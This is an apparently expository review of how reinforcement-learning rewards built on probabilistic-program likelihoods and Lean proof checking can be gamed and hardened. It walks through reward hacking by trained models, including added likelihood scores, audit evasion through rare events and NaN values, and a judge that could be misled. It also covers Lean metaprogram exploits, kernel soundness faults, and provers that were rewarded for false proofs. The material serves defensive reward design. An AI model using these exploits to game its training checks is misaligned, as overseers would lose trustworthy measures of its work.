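In a separate 12-step run, GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, read each program and labelled it as honest, likelihood hacking or evaluator hacking. Evaluator hacking means gaming the reward while leaving the data distribution normalised. Of the 9,203 programs that ran, GPT-5.2 labelled 9,198 as honest, five as likelihood hacking and none as evaluator hacking. A program lost 100 points only if GPT-5.2's confidence was at least 0.8, so two of the five kept their reward.

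One of the penalised programs added log(1 + exp(−d·n)) to its log-weight under the name "data_structure". The number of binary values, d, was 3, and n is presumably the number of observations, so the bonus is at most 0.049 nats. The exact audit would have missed this program because it flags one only when log M differs from zero by more than 0.05. The judge detected the added score from the code's structure.

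This is an advantage over numerical tests, but a judge is not guaranteed to catch every exploit. Karwowski and colleagues did not measure how many it missed, and a trained model could learn to mislead it with comments or variable names. A rule that bans every pm.Potential would have caught the same program without relying on its label.

### How many published models fit

To estimate how restrictive SafeStan is, Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 distinct Stan models from textbooks, case studies, conference talks and online collections. A language model tried to translate each one into SafeStan. It left 315 unchanged, made minor mechanical changes to 406 and classified 442 as needing major changes. Karwowski and colleagues then ran the originals in Stan and the 721 compatible versions in SafeStan to confirm that the results matched.

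The next table shows why the remaining models do not fit and what share would fit if the designers removed the obstacles one after another.

| Obstacle | Models | Share that would then fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 721 | 62.0% |
| Flat or improper priors | 164 | 76.1% |
| No built-in finite mixture | 40 | 79.5% |
| Specialised likelihoods | 109 | 88.9% |
| Custom priors or processes | 43 | 92.6% |
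| Data that need rearranging | 50 | 96.9% |
| Other | 36 | 100% |

The projected 79.5% depends on proper priors and a built-in mixture. The mixture is straightforward because the formal language already has one. Karwowski and colleagues suggest replacing flat priors with very wide proper ones, perhaps automatically. This makes M equal to one, but the width affects the reward. Making a wide prior ten times wider barely changes the posterior, yet it lowers log Z by about 2.3 nats for each parameter. Choosing the width automatically could therefore give a good model a lower reward than a worse one.

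The specialised likelihoods are harder to accommodate. They include hidden Markov models, survival models with incomplete observations, and models that estimate animal populations from repeated captures. Many have hidden discrete states. Stan does not allow discrete parameters, so the program has to sum over the states itself and add the result to `target`. Designers could supply these likelihoods as built-in distributions, but would have to show that each is normalised.

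The 62% figure also depends heavily on one source. Of the 302 models from the statistician Michael Betancourt's case studies, 88% were compatible, compared with 53% of the others. On the other hand, nobody is reported to have checked the 442 negative verdicts, so some of those models may have a valid translation that the language model missed.

Some minor changes would be unsafe with an untrusted author. In one example from the instructions, a program calculates the mean of y before observing y, which SafeStan forbids. The translation supplies a second, unprotected copy of y and calculates the mean from that. This program never uses the mean, so the copy is harmless, but an attacker with access to the copy could write `y ~ normal(y_copy, 0.001)`. For any fixed value of the copy, M is one, and SafeStan would accept the program even though it predicts y from a copy of y. Reward designers would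 have to refuse such copies. Karwowski and colleagues do not report how many of the 406 translations use them.

### Normalised programs that fit badly

Neither checker tests whether a statistical model suits its data. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, asked language models to write probabilistic programs from neutral descriptions and found that 15% to 47% of those that ran were statistically misspecified. A typical error is to use a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, for counts that vary much more. Such a program can have M = 1 and pass SafeStan. A likelihood reward favours a better model if the language model writes one, but it cannot detect when all the candidates are poor.

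Xu and colleagues look for these errors with standard statistical checks. They simulate data from the fitted program and compare features such as the spread and the number of zeros with those of the real data. They also examine the sampler's diagnostics and the probability density the program assigns to held-out data. On 200 programs with planted errors, the checks found 88% when a correct program was available for comparison and between 62% and 78% without one. Tests of whether the program ran and returned finite values found none. *RefineStat*, which aims to correct mistakes by small language models, uses diagnostic checks and also requires valid distributions and well-formed parameters.

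These checks do not replace a test of normalisation. Xu and colleagues reject a program when its held-out density is too low, but not when it is too high. A custom distribution that doubles every density leaves the posterior and the simulated data unchanged but raises the held-out log-density by 0.69 nats per point. A program with this distribution would be more likely to pass their checks, but SafeStan would reject it for using a custom distribution.

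## Estimating the marginal likelihood without being misled by the estimate

The semantics assigns every program an exact Z(y), but Z is an integral over everything the program leaves unknown, and most such integrals have no formula. The reward program therefore approximates Z, using floating-point arithmetic with limited precision, so even a program with M = 1 can receive the wrong reward.

### Sequential Monte Carlo in steps

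The simplest way to estimate Z is to draw many parameter values from the prior and average their likelihoods. For the coin program with data (1, 1, 0), this means drawing biases p uniformly and averaging p²(1 − p). With 500 draws, the typical error is about 2.7%, or 0.027 nats. The method works badly when very few prior draws give the data a high likelihood, because those few then determine the average.

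Sequential Monte Carlo, which the coin experiment used with 500 draws, moves from the prior to the posterior in stages. At each stage the target is the prior times Lᵝ, where L is the likelihood and β rises from 0 to 1. The implementation in PyMC (2024) works as follows:

1. Draw N parameter values, called particles, from the prior and set β to 0.
2. Give each particle the weight L^(β′ − β), where β′ is the next value of β. Choose β′ so that the weighted particles are worth about N/2 equally weighted ones, or set it to 1 if that leaves more than N/2.
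3. Multiply the running estimate of Z by the average weight.
4. Draw N particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights.
5. Move each particle by random proposals, which the algorithm accepts or rejects so that the target for β′ stays the same.
6. Repeat from step 2 until β reaches 1.

With 500 particles, the data (1, 1, 0) need only one stage, because the weights at β = 1 leave the equivalent of about 365 particles. The data (1, 1, 1) need two stages, the first ending near β = 0.80.

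Resampling in step 4 discards poor particles and copies good ones. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) reports that resampling raised the average log-density per step from −9.86 to −2.77 in a model of sequences, using 10 particles over 40 time steps.

### An unbiased estimate with a biased logarithm

The estimate Ẑ is unbiased, which means that its average over many runs equals Z. The argument is short for two stages with fixed values of β. Let W₁ and W₂ be the average weights in the two stages, so that Ẑ = W₁W₂. Suppose the first-stage particles θᵢ have weights wᵢ, and let g(θᵢ) be the expected second-stage weight of a particle that starts at θᵢ and then moves. Resampling picks θᵢ with probability wᵢ/(N W₁), so W₂ has the expected value Σ wᵢ g(θᵢ)/(N W₁). Multiplying by W₁ gives

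E[W₁W₂ | first-stage particles] = (1/N) Σ wᵢ g(θᵢ)

The random quantity W₁ has cancelled. The right-hand side is an ordinary average over prior draws, and its expectation is the integral of prior × w × g. The moves leave the first-stage target, prior × w, unchanged, so replacing g with the second-stage weight doesn't change the integral. The product of the two weights is L, so the integral is Z. *Graphical model inference* (2019) gives a proof for any number of stages.

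The reward, however, is log Ẑ. If an estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 Z or 1.5 Z, it is right on average, but its logarithm is off by −0.69 or +0.41 nats, which averages −0.14. By Jensen's inequality, the average of log Ẑ is never above log Z. *A Lognormal Central Limit Theorem for Particle Approximations of Normalizing Constants* (Bérard, Del Moral and Doucet, 2013) shows that, under certain conditions, the error in log Ẑ approaches a Gaussian with variance s² and mean −s²/2 as the number of stages and the number of particles grow in proportion. In that limit, if the standard deviation is 1 nat, log Ẑ is too low by half a nat on average.

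PyMC's version doesn't quite meet the assumptions, because it chooses β from the particles. *Towards Automatic Model Comparison* (2013) notes that the estimate may then be biased. A remedy in *Unbiased and Consistent Nested Sampling via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2018) is to run the algorithm once to choose the settings and again with those settings fixed.

### Selecting the luckiest estimate

Suppose a reward program scores 160 equally good programs (the number per prompt in the coin experiment) with independent Gaussian errors. The largest error averages about 2.7 standard deviations, so the highest score is too high by that amount on average. The next table, which is illustrative rather than measured, also subtracts the bias of s²/2.

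| Standard deviation s (nats) | Average error | Average of the largest of 160 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.005 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 3.3 |
| 3 | −4.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | −12.5 | 0.9 |

Unbiasedness limits overestimation even if the errors are not Gaussian. Each ratio Ẑ/Z averages 1, so the sum of 160 ratios averages 160, and the largest ratio cannot exceed the sum. The largest error in log Ẑ therefore averages at most log 160, or 5.1 nats, whereas an added score has no such limit.

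The structure of a generated program can make the estimate of its marginal likelihood noisier. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* reports that with 20 particles and 100 time steps, the error in log Ẑ grew sharply as the model's long-range dependence increased. For a simpler example, suppose a program has a hidden switch that is on with probability 1/5,000 and makes the data 5,000 times as likely. Such a program can still be normalised. If the reward program averages over 500 prior draws, about 90% of estimates include no draw with the switch on and are 0.69 nats too low. Most of the others include one such draw and are 1.7 nats too high. Among 160 estimates, at least one is almost certain to be at least 1.7 nats too high.

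A noisy estimate can help a program if someone keeps only the highest-scoring one. It does not help on average if someone weights programs by their estimated likelihood, because noise leaves the expected value of an unbiased estimate unchanged. If the weights are then scaled to sum to one, noise lowers the program's expected share. Noise also shouldn't help in the coin experiment, where GRPO only subtracted the group average from each reward. Random errors then average out over many updates, leaving only the downward bias, which counts against noisy programs. Karwowski and colleagues mention attacks on approximate inference as future work and report no experiment on them.

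Binary data also offer some protection. If a PyMC program only observes binary values under discrete distributions, no weight exceeds 1, so Ẑ can't exceed 1 either. The positive rewards in the coin experiment must therefore have come from something else, such as an added score. An honest program could get a positive reward by luck only if it contained extra terms that average out.

A second estimate with new random numbers removes the selection effect, because the winner's new error is independent of the error that made it win. More particles also help, but the error usually shrinks only with the square root of their number, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many.

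### What numerical audits of M can miss

The audit over all eight coin datasets allowed log M to differ from zero by up to 0.05. For the honest uniform-bias program with 500 particles, sampling error in log M is roughly 0.017 nats, so the tolerance is about three standard deviations. An honest program with noisier estimates could fail the audit.

Passing proves little, as Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge. A program that adds 0.015 nats per flip passes with three flips but would gain 15 nats with a thousand. Rare events are harder to detect. Suppose a program adds 20 nats whenever a uniform random draw falls below one in a million. Its M is about 486, but 500 prior draws have only a 0.05% chance of including such a value, so the audit will almost always report an M near 1. (The reward estimate usually misses the bonus as well.)

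The periodic audits also covered very few programs. If 1% of the programs in a batch were exploits, a sample of eight would contain none 92% of the time. Enumeration doesn't scale either, since 20 flips have more than a million possible outcomes.

A check that needs less computation measures how much the added terms contribute at a single draw from the posterior. Karwowski and colleagues found two kinds of exploit that this misses. One added the log of the ratio of two separately drawn probabilities. The ratio was close to 1 at a typical draw, but its average was much larger because the denominator was sometimes tiny.

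Showing that a program's M exceeds 1 is easier than showing that it doesn't, because Z(y) is never negative. If the values of Z(y) for a few datasets already add up to more than 1, the other datasets cannot bring M back down. In the later audit of 108 high-reward programs, such lower bounds counted as evidence. Sampling error can still make an estimate too high, but if Z(y) is at most 1, the log of an unbiased estimate has at most a 1 in 22,000 chance of reaching 10 nats.

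For the regression programs in Stan, the data were continuous and there was one unknown slope. Karwowski and colleagues used quadrature, which replaces an integral with a weighted sum over selected points. For a small share of programs, they estimated

M = ∫ Z(training data and (x, y)) / Z(training data) dy

with an inner sum over slopes and an outer sum over values of y. This is the total mass of the prediction for one new point. A constant bonus cancels here, as it does in the reward.

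Quadrature evaluates the density only at the selected points. If a program's density integrates to 1 but half of that probability lies in a spike between two points, the audit reports an M of about 1/2. Adding the same spike to a complete Gaussian makes the true M 1.5, but the audit reports 1. The inner sum likewise omits slopes outside its range.

Slowly falling densities cause another problem, because much of their mass can lie beyond the last point. Karwowski and colleagues therefore flagged programs whose predictive density did not decay at large values of |y|, which they say happened very rarely. But decay does not guarantee a finite integral, since a density that falls like 1/|y| has an infinite one.

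### Constants that Stan leaves out

Even an exact integral gives the wrong reward if the software integrates the wrong function. This happens with `~` statements in Stan, which can drop every factor that doesn't depend on the unknown parameters, according to Stan's user's guide. The function `normal_lupdf` also drops these factors, while `normal_lpdf` keeps the full density.

This is harmless for posterior sampling, but a likelihood reward needs the missing factors, which differ from program to program:

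| Statement, where mu and lambda are unknown | Factor Stan can omit | M |
|---|---|---|
| `y ~ normal(mu, 1)` | 1/√(2π) | 2.51 |
| `y ~ normal(mu, 1000)` | 1/(1000√(2π)) | 2,507 |
| `y ~ poisson(lambda)` | 1/y! | Infinite if lambda can exceed 1 |
| `y ~ normal(0, 1)` | The whole density | Infinite |

The second row shows how this can reverse a ranking. On the regression data, a program with the right mean and standard deviation (2.3) averages −2.25 nats per point, while one with a standard deviation of 1,000 averages −7.83. Without the constants, the scores become −0.5 and almost 0. The program that predicts practically nothing would then get the higher reward, and training could find it without any added score.

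The guide also states that Stan does not define which constant it drops, so a software update could change a reward that depends on that constant. Karwowski and colleagues kept the constants by setting `log_prob_propto=0`. This setting belongs in the scoring code, because the system that generates the programs would have no incentive to include factors that lower the score.

### Overflow and undefined values

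Double-precision numbers go up to about 10³⁰⁸, so 10²⁰⁰ × 10²⁰⁰, an example from Stan's *arithmetic precision*, overflows to positive infinity. Likelihoods more often underflow. The product of a thousand densities of 0.2 is too small to represent, so the computer rounds it to zero, and its logarithm becomes minus infinity.

Software therefore adds log-densities instead of multiplying densities. Averaging over parameter values still requires sums of likelihoods, and *Log Sum of Exponentials for Robust Sums on the Log Scale* describes the standard solution:

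log(eᵘ + eᵛ) = m + log(eᵘ⁻ᵐ + eᵛ⁻ᵐ), where m is the larger of u and v

With u = −1000 and v = −1001, both exponentials on the left round to zero, but the right-hand side gives −999.69.

Undefined values are easier to miss. Operations such as √(−1), or infinity minus infinity, return not-a-number (NaN). The regression reward subtracts one log Z from another, so it is NaN if both are infinite. Stan's *Floating Point Arithmetic* warns that equality and order comparisons with NaN are always false. An audit that flags a program only if |log M| > 0.05 will therefore pass one whose log M is NaN.

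Capping the reward can give the same error the maximum reward. In Python, `min(20, x)` returns 20 when x is NaN, while `min(x, 20)` returns NaN. A reward program should test for infinite and undefined values before it compares or caps anything.

How the reward program handles numerical failures also matters. In PyMC's 2024 code, a NaN likelihood among the prior draws makes the run fail, but a NaN in a later proposal only makes the algorithm reject that proposal. The coin experiment excluded programs that failed to run from the update, so they received neither reward nor penalty. If a reward program treats numerical failures this way, a program being scored could benefit by failing on exactly the datasets it predicts badly. Penalizing failure removes that incentive.

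### What researchers can certify

Guaranteed bounds replace a random estimate with two numbers that provably enclose the true value. For the coin program, one can divide the possible biases into 300 equal slices and find the smallest and largest value of p²(1 − p) in each. Averaging the smallest values gives a lower bound on Z, and averaging the largest gives an upper bound. These bounds place log Z(1, 1, 0) between −2.491 and −2.479. If the software rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, the guarantee covers rounding errors too.

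*Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) gives bounds for very general languages, which allow recursion and continuous random draws. This generality takes a lot of computation. The simple slicing method needs 8.1 billion boxes for four unknowns with 300 slices each, although better methods can use fewer.

*Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) covers discrete programs with loops and conditioning. Following a loop for a limited number of rounds gives a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, because the remaining runs can only add weight. An upper bound is harder because it must limit how much those runs add. If a loop tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, the runs that continue after 20 tosses have a total probability of about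 one in a million, so they add at most that much if no weight exceeds 1. The method finds bounds automatically, including ones whose tails shrink geometrically. They converge to the exact posterior as the analysis follows more rounds, but each round adds to the running time.

A reward program could return the logarithm of the lower bound. No program could then gain from estimation error, because its reward would never exceed log Z. However, a good program with a loose bound would score too low, so training would also favour programs that are easy to bound.

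Exact inference avoids this by restricting the language. For n flips with k ones, the uniform-bias program has Z = k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, which a computer can evaluate without sampling. Programs with finitely many discrete choices also have an exact Z, but with 30 binary unknowns a naive method must go through about a billion combinations. Karwowski and colleagues cite two systems that aim to do better: one by Holtzen, Van den Broeck and Millstein (2020) for discrete programs, and SPPL by Saad, Rinard and Mansinghka (2021). Their speed depends on how much structure the program has.

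Compiler verification addresses a different error, in which the running code computes a density other than the one in the source program. *Verified Density Compilation for a Probabilistic Programming Language*, by Tassarotti and Tristan, presents ProbCompCert, a compiler for a subset of Stan. They verified several key stages of it in Coq, but not the whole compiler. In *A Verified Compiler for Probability Density Functions*, Eberl, Hölzl and Nipkow (2015) had earlier built a fully verified compiler in Isabelle for a smaller language. Baudart, Burroni and colleagues (2021) proved the correctness of a scheme that translates any Stan model into a generative language such as Pyro. The proofs are done once, so they need not slow down each evaluation, and Baudart and colleagues' NumPyro version ran 2.3 times as fast as Stan on average.

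For a likelihood reward, such a theorem has to show that the compiler preserves the density exactly. Preserving it up to a constant factor is enough for posterior sampling but would allow the errors in the table above. Even with a verified compiler, other software must compute the integral. Bagnall, Stewart and Banerjee's verified samplers (PLDI 2023) do not solve this problem, since correct posterior samples do not by themselves give Z.

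Variational inference, which is often faster than sampling, fits a simple distribution q to the posterior and reports

E_q[log(prior × likelihood) − log q] = log Z − KL(q ‖ posterior)

The result is a lower bound on log Z, but the software usually estimates the expectation from random draws, so an individual estimate can still exceed log Z. Lee, Yu, Rival and Yang (2020), whom Karwowski and colleagues cite, work on verifying that this method is sound for a given program. This kind of check is done before the run and adds no computation to each draw. It does not show how close q is to the posterior, so two programs with the same Z can still receive different rewards.

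## Proof checkers as reward programs: the case of Lean

A likelihood reward depends on an integral that software can usually only approximate. Formal proofs avoid this problem, because a proof either follows the rules of its logic or it doesn't. Programs called proof assistants check whether a proof follows those rules, and developers who train language models on mathematics often use one called Lean.

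The designers supply a theorem statement and the model writes the proof. For example, this theorem states that the order of addition doesn't matter for natural numbers:

```
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  exact Nat.add_comm a b
```

Everything before `:=` is the fixed statement, and everything after it is the proof. The reward is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used this reward with GRPO. Each iteration sampled 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems, so Lean had to check 8,192 proofs per iteration.

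In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type. For example, `fun a b => Nat.add_comm a b` proves that a + b = b + a for all natural numbers. It is a function that takes two numbers and returns a proof of the equation for them. The proof kernel, the small core that makes the final check, confirms that the expression has the required type. The rules of Lean's type theory therefore specify the reward exactly.

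Lean's proof kernel is deliberately incomplete. It sometimes fails to establish that two expressions are equal by definition, and so rejects a valid proof. A soundness fault, which lets the kernel accept an invalid proof, is much worse because it usually allows a proof of False, the statement that should have no proof. Every other statement follows from False, so a model that exploits one such fault can earn the full reward on every theorem.

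### The software around the proof kernel

The proof kernel does not process the model's text directly; a parser first turns it into a syntax tree. Lean files can define new notation, so a submission could redefine a symbol in the theorem statement and change what the statement means without changing how it looks.

Next, the elaborator works out what the text leaves implicit, such as which kind of addition "+" stands for, and runs the tactics. A tactic, such as `exact` in the example, is a program that builds part of a proof. Unfinished parts get a placeholder called `sorry`, which Lean normally warns about. If a bug suppresses the warning, an unfinished proof can look complete.

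A submission can define its own tactics, which are metaprograms, or programs that run while Lean compiles a file. According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the official Lean Language Reference, metaprograms can do anything on the computer that runs them. They can also add a theorem to Lean's records without the proof kernel checking it. Once a metaprogram has compromised a system, no later check run on that system is reliable.

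Lean stores its results in compiled files, which it loads straight into memory without validating their format. A forged file could therefore corrupt any program that reads it, including a checker.

A fault in any of these layers can produce a false positive even if the proof kernel is perfect. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes such a fault in a low-level function for slicing strings. Researchers at the security company found it while trying out GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, on code review, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's editor showed its usual check marks next to a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

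Some features enlarge the trusted base by design. The tactic `native_decide` settles a calculation by running compiled code and adds the result as an axiom, which is much faster than calculating it step by step in the proof kernel. The proof then depends on Lean's compiler and on every library annotation that replaces a definition with faster code. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that faults in this machinery have already led to proofs of False.

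### Four official checks

The manual describes four checks, each stricter than the one before:

| Check | What it adds | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | The proof kernel accepted a proof of this theorem, so no step is missing | Imported files and any axioms they declare |
| Listing the axioms | Reveals `sorry` in earlier results, and custom axioms | The honesty of whoever wrote the imported files |
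| lean4checker | Sends the stored proofs through the proof kernel again, which exposes theorems that bypassed it | The format of the stored files, the meaning of the statement, and an uncompromised computer |
| comparator | Builds the proof in a sandbox and compares its statement with a trusted copy | The sandbox, comparator's own code, Lean's logic and its proof kernel |

An ordinary Lean proof depends on at most three standard axioms. A proof that uses native evaluation also depends on `Lean.trustCompiler`. lean4checker and comparator have no access to the compiler, so they cannot check such proofs, and a strict reward program has to reject them.

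How many of these checks a proof needs depends on who wrote it. The manual distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or try to mislead. It classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. It recommends comparator for high-risk cases such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes. Reinforcement learning isn't on that list but clearly belongs there, because no one reviews thousands of proofs per iteration and the model gets a reward for any proof that passes.

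People often skip the stricter checks. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which included some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians who use Lean, notes that for many such results, nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests.

lean4checker is not enough against a hostile author. In a discussion in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive, a participant sent a malformed declaration directly to the proof kernel and obtained another false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It passed both lean4checker and SafeVerify, a community tool for judging untrusted submissions. The axiom list looked normal too. The participant pointed out that the trick could in principle have claimed bounties on a website that pays for proofs.

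### How comparator reaches a verdict

Comparator takes two files. The challenge contains the theorem statement with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the solution contains the same statement with a real proof. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, it then goes through six steps:

1. It compiles the challenge in a sandbox, which limits what the process can change on the computer.
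2. It exports the compiled challenge to a plain data format, again in a sandbox.
3. It compiles and exports the solution in the same way.
4. It checks that every definition used in the theorem statement is identical in both exports.
5. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
6. It sends the exported solution through Lean's proof kernel, and optionally through nanoda, an independent proof kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

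The order of the steps matters because all code from the submission runs in step 3, inside the sandbox, and the later steps handle only inert data. Comparator also avoids loading Lean's compiled files into its own memory. Step 4 deals with redefined notation by comparing how Lean interprets the statements instead of how they look.

The guarantee holds only if the sandbox is not breached, the challenge and everything it imports are trustworthy, and at least one of the proof kernels in use is correct. It also requires that nobody compiled the solution or any other hostile file beforehand, because that could have altered the challenge.

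This last condition is awkward for training, where the reward program continually compiles hostile files. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) uses Kimina Lean Server, which saves start-up time by reusing a pool of running Lean processes for successive proofs. However, a metaprogram in one submission might be able to affect the verdict on the next. A careful design would start each proof from a clean copy of the environment and keep the exported challenge where no submission can reach it.

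Comparator gives a weaker guarantee when the model must supply an answer as well as a proof. Suppose the challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by leaving a blank for a statement equivalent to it. The intended answer is "True" or "False", but a model could fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself, and comparator would accept the trivial proof of equivalence. The documentation therefore requires an additional check of every filled blank, possibly by a person.

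### A prover that benefited from a Lean fault

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 shows how such a false positive can look like progress. Ren and colleagues trained two models, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters, and tested them on PutnamBench, a set of 658 problems from a North American university competition. The larger model solved 49 problems, and the smaller one solved 13 others, which raised the total to 62.

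When the models wrote proofs without first reasoning in words, the small model solved 23 problems with 1,024 attempts at each, while the large one solved only 16. Reasoning first helped the large model greatly but reduced the small model's total to 11. Ren and colleagues called the finding unexpected and described it under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". They noticed that the small model often used two library functions for the sizes of finite sets, which the large model's proofs lacked, and suggested that this technique explained the small model's success.

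Ammanamanchi and colleagues traced at least three of the published proofs to a fault in Lean. One was a solution from miniF2F, a collection of mostly school-level problems, and two were PutnamBench solutions from the small model. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a useful result, could report success without producing a theorem that had passed the proof kernel, and the usual warning about `sorry` did not appear. The kernel had never checked these proofs, so it was not at fault. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* credits Ren and colleagues themselves with reporting the model's use of the fault.

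Ren and colleagues ran their tests with Lean 4.9.0. If they trained with the same version, each of these false proofs would also have earned the full reward in training. GRPO reinforces such proofs most strongly on hard theorems, where few attempts produce a valid proof. But three proofs do not show how often this happened in training, or how many of the 13 additional solutions depended on the fault.

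Lean's developers have since fixed the fault. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using patched versions, inspecting the axiom list and applying the strictest available check to the training reward itself. They welcome comparator but cite the `apply?` fault as one problem it does not address. However, comparator's documented steps suggest that it would help, because a theorem that never reached the proof kernel should be missing or incomplete in the export.

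In a later prover, *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the reward checked that the code passed Lean and that the target theorem kept its original wording, but the model could edit everything around the theorem. It learned to exploit this with custom commands and helper definitions. The developers wrote a parser that searches each submission for such constructs, and resumed training from step 80 with the repaired reward. The pass rates then indicated that the cheating had largely stopped. Like SafePyMC's list of banned constructs, this parser catches only the tricks its developers anticipated, whereas comparator checks whether the statement's meaning has changed.

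### Soundness faults in 2026

In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found a series of faults in Lean's proof kernel. Patrick Hulin discovered the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), this fault let a hostile metaprogram obtain a proof of False, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Such programs already had cruder ways to cheat, and the fault did not affect comparator.

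Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Kumar's disproof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Kumar's own investigation of the proof kernel showed that the disproof was nevertheless invalid.

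On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

The disproof depended on two unrelated faults. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its values, and its definition can have phantom parameters, which none of its parts mention. In certain nested definitions, Lean's proof kernel never checked the types of the arguments for these parameters. nanoda checked them but did not check the type name in expressions that extract a field from a structure. nanoda's developers had fixed that fault a week before Gopinathan's report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that Comparator offered no protection by itself, because the invalid proof survived the export.

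skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes from the account by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. Kumar believed that the overlap between the two faults was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested another explanation for the timing, which is that models had recently become strong enough to find such faults.

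In August, OpenAI's Daniel Selsam reported a fault in the proof kernel's cache of earlier comparisons. The cache treated equality as transitive, meaning that if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. This holds in mathematics, but the kernel's incomplete equality test could accept the first two comparisons and reject the third. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* shows that the result also depended on hash collisions, in which two different expressions have the same short numerical fingerprint. The same comparison could therefore succeed at one point and fail at another. This allowed the kernel to generate a recursion rule that disagreed with its own type, and nothing checked that they matched. An OpenAI agent used the fault to produce two different proofs of False.

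The next table lists these faults and three others from August, and gives for each the missing check and a tool that still rejected the false proofs.

| Fixed in | Missing check or safeguard | Still rejected by |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | Opaque definitions must not contain free variables, names that refer to nothing | comparator |
| 4.32.2 | Arguments for phantom parameters must have the right type | Up-to-date nanoda |
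| 4.33.0 | Some type levels can simplify to the level of propositions | nanoda |
| 4.33.1 | Cached comparisons must not depend on earlier ones | nanoda |
| 4.33.1 | A supposed proposition must really have the type of a proposition | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| 4.33.1 | The counter of references to an object must not overflow | nanoda |

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describe the August fixes. Lean 4.33.1 also added a safeguard that checks every generated recursion rule against its type, so it can catch a mismatch whatever the cause.

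Other proof assistants have had soundness faults. Seven were found in Rocq in 2026 with the help of Claude, Anthropic's model. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, mentions earlier faults in Rocq in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the false Collatz disproof.

### More proof kernels, or less in each

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) lists three responses to faults like these. One can check each proof again with an independent proof kernel, prove the proof kernel itself correct, or keep it small enough for people to check. (Even a perfect proof kernel relies on the consistency of Lean's logic, which that logic cannot prove about itself if it is consistent.)

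In the passages that skybrian quotes, de Moura argues that independent checking still works, because the false disproof in the Collatz case needed a separate fault in each of two programs. He also argues that users must keep both programs up to date. The organisation that develops Lean has promised to invest in more independent checkers.

A second proof kernel is especially useful in training, because a false proof that only one kernel accepts gets no reward. Suppose Lean's kernel and nanoda each wrongly accept one attempt in 10,000, for unrelated reasons. At 8,192 proofs per iteration, a reward program that used only one of them would reward a false proof in most iterations. A program that required both to accept would do so about once in 12,000 iterations.

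This calculation fails if the two programs share a fault, as some do. The fault with supposed propositions affected both Lean and nanoda, so a single trick worked on both. Lean's proof kernel and lean4lean shared the Collatz fault because lean4lean's treatment of inductive types is a port of the official code. The calculation also assumes that the model searches blindly. A model that knows of a fault in each program can exploit both in one proof, as the Collatz disproof did.

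Paulson's alternative comes from Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant of the 1970s. He explains in *50 years of proof assistants* that LCF had a data type for theorems, and only a small proof kernel could create values of that type, by applying the rules of the logic. All other code had to go through the kernel to prove a theorem. Isabelle's standard logic follows this approach for inductive types, constructing them from simpler notions outside the kernel. A mistake in that construction should make a definition fail rather than let a false theorem pass. Lean's proof kernel, by contrast, handles inductive types itself.

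The 2026 faults support both positions. The phantom parameters and the faulty recursion rules both involved inductive types, so keeping inductive types out of the proof kernel would have left fewer opportunities for error there. But the counter that overflowed was in the software that manages Lean's memory, and a smaller proof kernel running on that software could have had the same problem. nanoda was unaffected because it doesn't use that software.

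Lean also differs from LCF in keeping its proofs as expressions, which lets other programs check them again. LCF didn't need to store whole proofs, because its data type already guaranteed each theorem. That saved memory but left no stored proof for an independent checker to work on.

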